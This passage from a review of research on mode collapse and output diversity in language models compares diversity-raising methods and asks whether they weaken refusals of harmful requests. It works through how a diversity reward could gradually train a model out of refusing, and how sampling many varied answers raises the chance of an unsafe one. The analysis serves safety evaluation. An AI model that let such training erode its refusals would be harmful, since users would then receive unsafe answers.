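| Gemma 3 27B | 5.8% → 40.1% | 2.27 → 2.86 | 0.72 → 0.68 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.4% → 18.8% | 3.39 → 3.13 | 0.48 → 0.46 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 36.2% → 73.0% | 3.79 → 2.18 | 0.46 → 0.33 |

Eight of the 12 models improved on both measures of variety, much as Qwen3 and Gemma did. GPT-OSS's answers became twice as varied but much less useful. Arithmetic reasoning declined most across the models, possibly because the training consisted of short answers with no written reasoning. However, 11 of the 12 models predicted ordinary text as well as before or better, so the training did not simply flatten all their probabilities.

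Gemma 3 27B is also the model whose simulated Taiwanese voters became less varied after refusal ablation. The two experiments measured different things, but in this model a little practice with random numbers evidently brought out variety that removing refusal did not.

Baldelli and colleagues tested six aspects of behaviour, but not refusal. Their training could still have weakened refusals, even though the data contain nothing harmful. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, the 2026 study of varied refusals described earlier, further fine-tuning weakened refusals even when the new data was an ordinary instruction dataset. Baldelli and colleagues trained only briefly and changed few weights, which makes a large loss of refusals less likely, but only a test on harmful requests could show whether one occurred.

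### Rewarding answers that differ

Reinforcement learning usually scores each answer by itself, so a model can earn the highest reward by repeating its best answer. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) changes this by scoring answers in groups. For each training prompt, the model answers six times, each time with an instruction that assigns it a numbered role from 1 to 6. The numbers carry no meaning of their own. The reward for answer $i$ is

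$$r_i = \lambda_q\, r_{\text{quality}} + \lambda_d\, g_i\, d_i + \text{penalties}, \qquad d_i = \min_{j \ne i} \frac{1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)}{2}$$

where $d_i$ is the distance in meaning to the most similar of the other five answers. The gate $g_i$ is 1 if a separate reward model scores the answer above a threshold and 0 if it does not. The threshold depends on how well the original model did on the same prompt. An answer therefore earns nothing for being different unless it is also reasonably good. The penalties discourage cheap ways of being different, such as switching language.

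After this training, Qwen3 8B named 40 different shades of blue in 100 answers, compared with 18 for the original. On four sets of prompts about scientific ideas and creative writing, its average Vendi score rose from 2.0 to 3.9 with written reasoning turned off. Part of that gain comes from differences between the prompts, since each answer follows a different role instruction. But the instructions alone did much less. With the same roles, the trained model's mean embedding distance was 77% higher than the untrained model's.

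Without the gate, when the reward depended only on difference, the answers were the most varied of all, but accuracy under the role instructions collapsed.

Without the role instruction, the model returns to its standard mode and gives one ordinary answer. In that mode, its average score on seven capability tests rose from 62.9% to 73.2%, with most of the gain coming from two of them. *Forty Shades of Blue* lists the risk of varied but misleading or unsafe answers among its limitations and offers the standard mode as a partial safeguard. That the standard mode provides this protection is an assumption, because none of the seven tests measures refusal of harmful requests.

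Refusal needs to be checked separately because rewarding varied answers could weaken it. Suppose a harmful request appears in training, and five of the six answers are the same refusal while the sixth complies. Each refusal has a distance of 0 from its nearest neighbour and earns no reward for difference. The sixth answer might have a distance of 0.4 and would earn that reward if it passed the gate, which depends on how much higher the reward model scores refusals. Capability scores would look the same whether the method left refusal unchanged or slowly trained it away.

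### Why raters' preferences can narrow a model

In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed typicality bias as an explanation for mode collapse that doesn't involve safety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises this bias as annotators' tendency to prefer answers that are likely under a base model, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A reward model that learned their preferences perfectly would also learn this bias, and collecting more ratings of the same kind would not remove it.

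The account can be put as a formula. Suppose that the reward for an answer is its quality $q(y)$ plus $a$ times the log-probability that the model gave it before reinforcement learning. Suppose also that training applies a penalty of strength $k$ for moving away from that starting model, as is usual. The best possible policy is then

$$\pi(y) \propto p_{\text{start}}(y)^{\,1 + a/k}\; e^{\,q(y)/k}$$

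Among answers of equal quality, only the first factor matters. It has the same form as sampling at a temperature of $1/(1 + a/k)$, which is below 1 whenever raters favour typical answers.

For example, take three equally good jokes that the starting model tells 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If $a/k$ is 4, training changes these shares to 92%, 7% and 1%. The effective number of jokes falls from 2.8 to 1.4, although no rater thought the rarer jokes were lower in quality and none of the jokes was risky. A weak penalty allows a large improvement in quality but also makes $a/k$ large, so even a mild preference for typical answers could have a strong effect.

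In West and Potts's poetry ratings, preference correlated with pleasantness and hardly at all with originality, which is compatible with this account. But the account applies only to training that uses preferences. Olmo 3's Think line lost most of its variety before preference training, so raters could have caused that loss only indirectly, through the models that wrote its fine-tuning examples. Supervised fine-tuning also doesn't always reduce a model's variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that some models start out more varied than their target, and that fine-tuning can raise or lower variety to bring it closer to the target.

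### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues proposed a remedy, also called Verbalized Sampling, that requires no training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking a model for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability. The user then draws one at random according to the stated probabilities. This adds variety because a model asked for one joke typically gives the most familiar one, whereas a list of five has to include others.

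Even a very predictable model can give users varied answers. Suppose a model always returns the same list of five jokes and gives each a probability of 20%. Its reply has an effective number of 1, but the jokes the user ends up with have an effective number of 5.

The benefit of Verbalized Sampling seems to come from asking for many answers, and the stated probabilities may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with simply asking for all the answers and found that it did about as well or worse. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, the original Verbalized Sampling prompt scored 77.6% on coverage, which measures how much of the range of answers a list includes. The plain request scored 92.8%. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the scores were 89.3% and 92.4%.

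Either way, the method changes no weights, so any variety it produces was already available in the aligned model. This is direct evidence that getting those answers does not require removing refusals, at least on harmless subjects.

The model might refuse harmful requests less reliably when asked for several answers, since that is a different prompt. The coverage comparison doesn't test this, which would require counting refusals of harmful requests made in the same format. Of the work on the three training methods, only Klypa and Cherednichenko's measures refusal.

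### Whether variety itself weakens safety

Raising the sampling temperature to get more varied answers also makes a model's refusals less predictable, because temperature affects every choice the model makes. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and found that their decisions to refuse changed between random seeds at a rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.0. Testing one answer per prompt gave the same result as repeated sampling only 92.5% of the time, so the paper recommends at least three answers per prompt. Klypa and Cherednichenko met that standard by using ten.

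Two findings seem to conflict on whether variety is dangerous. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty, 2026) found that sampling more answers to a harmful request, and more varied ones, makes it more likely that at least one is unsafe. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026) found that when a system generates a pool of candidate answers and selects one, a less varied pool can make the selected answer less safe.

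They are compatible because they count different events. For example, a system could generate ten candidates, each with a 5% chance of being unsafe, and then select a safe one if there is one.

| Pool of ten candidates | Chance that at least one is unsafe | Chance that the selected answer is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 5% | 5% |
| All independent | 40% | Practically zero |

The more varied pool is eight times as likely to contain an unsafe answer, but a selector that prefers safe answers would almost never return one, because all ten candidates would have to be unsafe. A selector that picked at random would return an unsafe answer 5% of the time from either pool, and one that preferred unsafe answers would do so 40% of the time from the varied pool.

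Nahin and colleagues' result is also weaker evidence about variety alone than their title suggests, because the adversarial narrowing in their experiments pushed the candidates toward harm as well as toward each other. Candidates can be alike without being harmful, as in a pool of ten identical refusals.

For someone who receives a single answer, safety depends on how often the model refuses that request. As the earlier calculation of refusal entropy implies, a model can have twenty ways to end a story, or to phrase a refusal, without any change in that rate. Extra variety becomes a safety problem when it affects whether the model refuses or complies. A training method that aims at variety therefore needs to be tested on harmful requests, with many answers sampled for each, and the results should include both the average refusal rate and the share of requests that got at least one unsafe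 answer.
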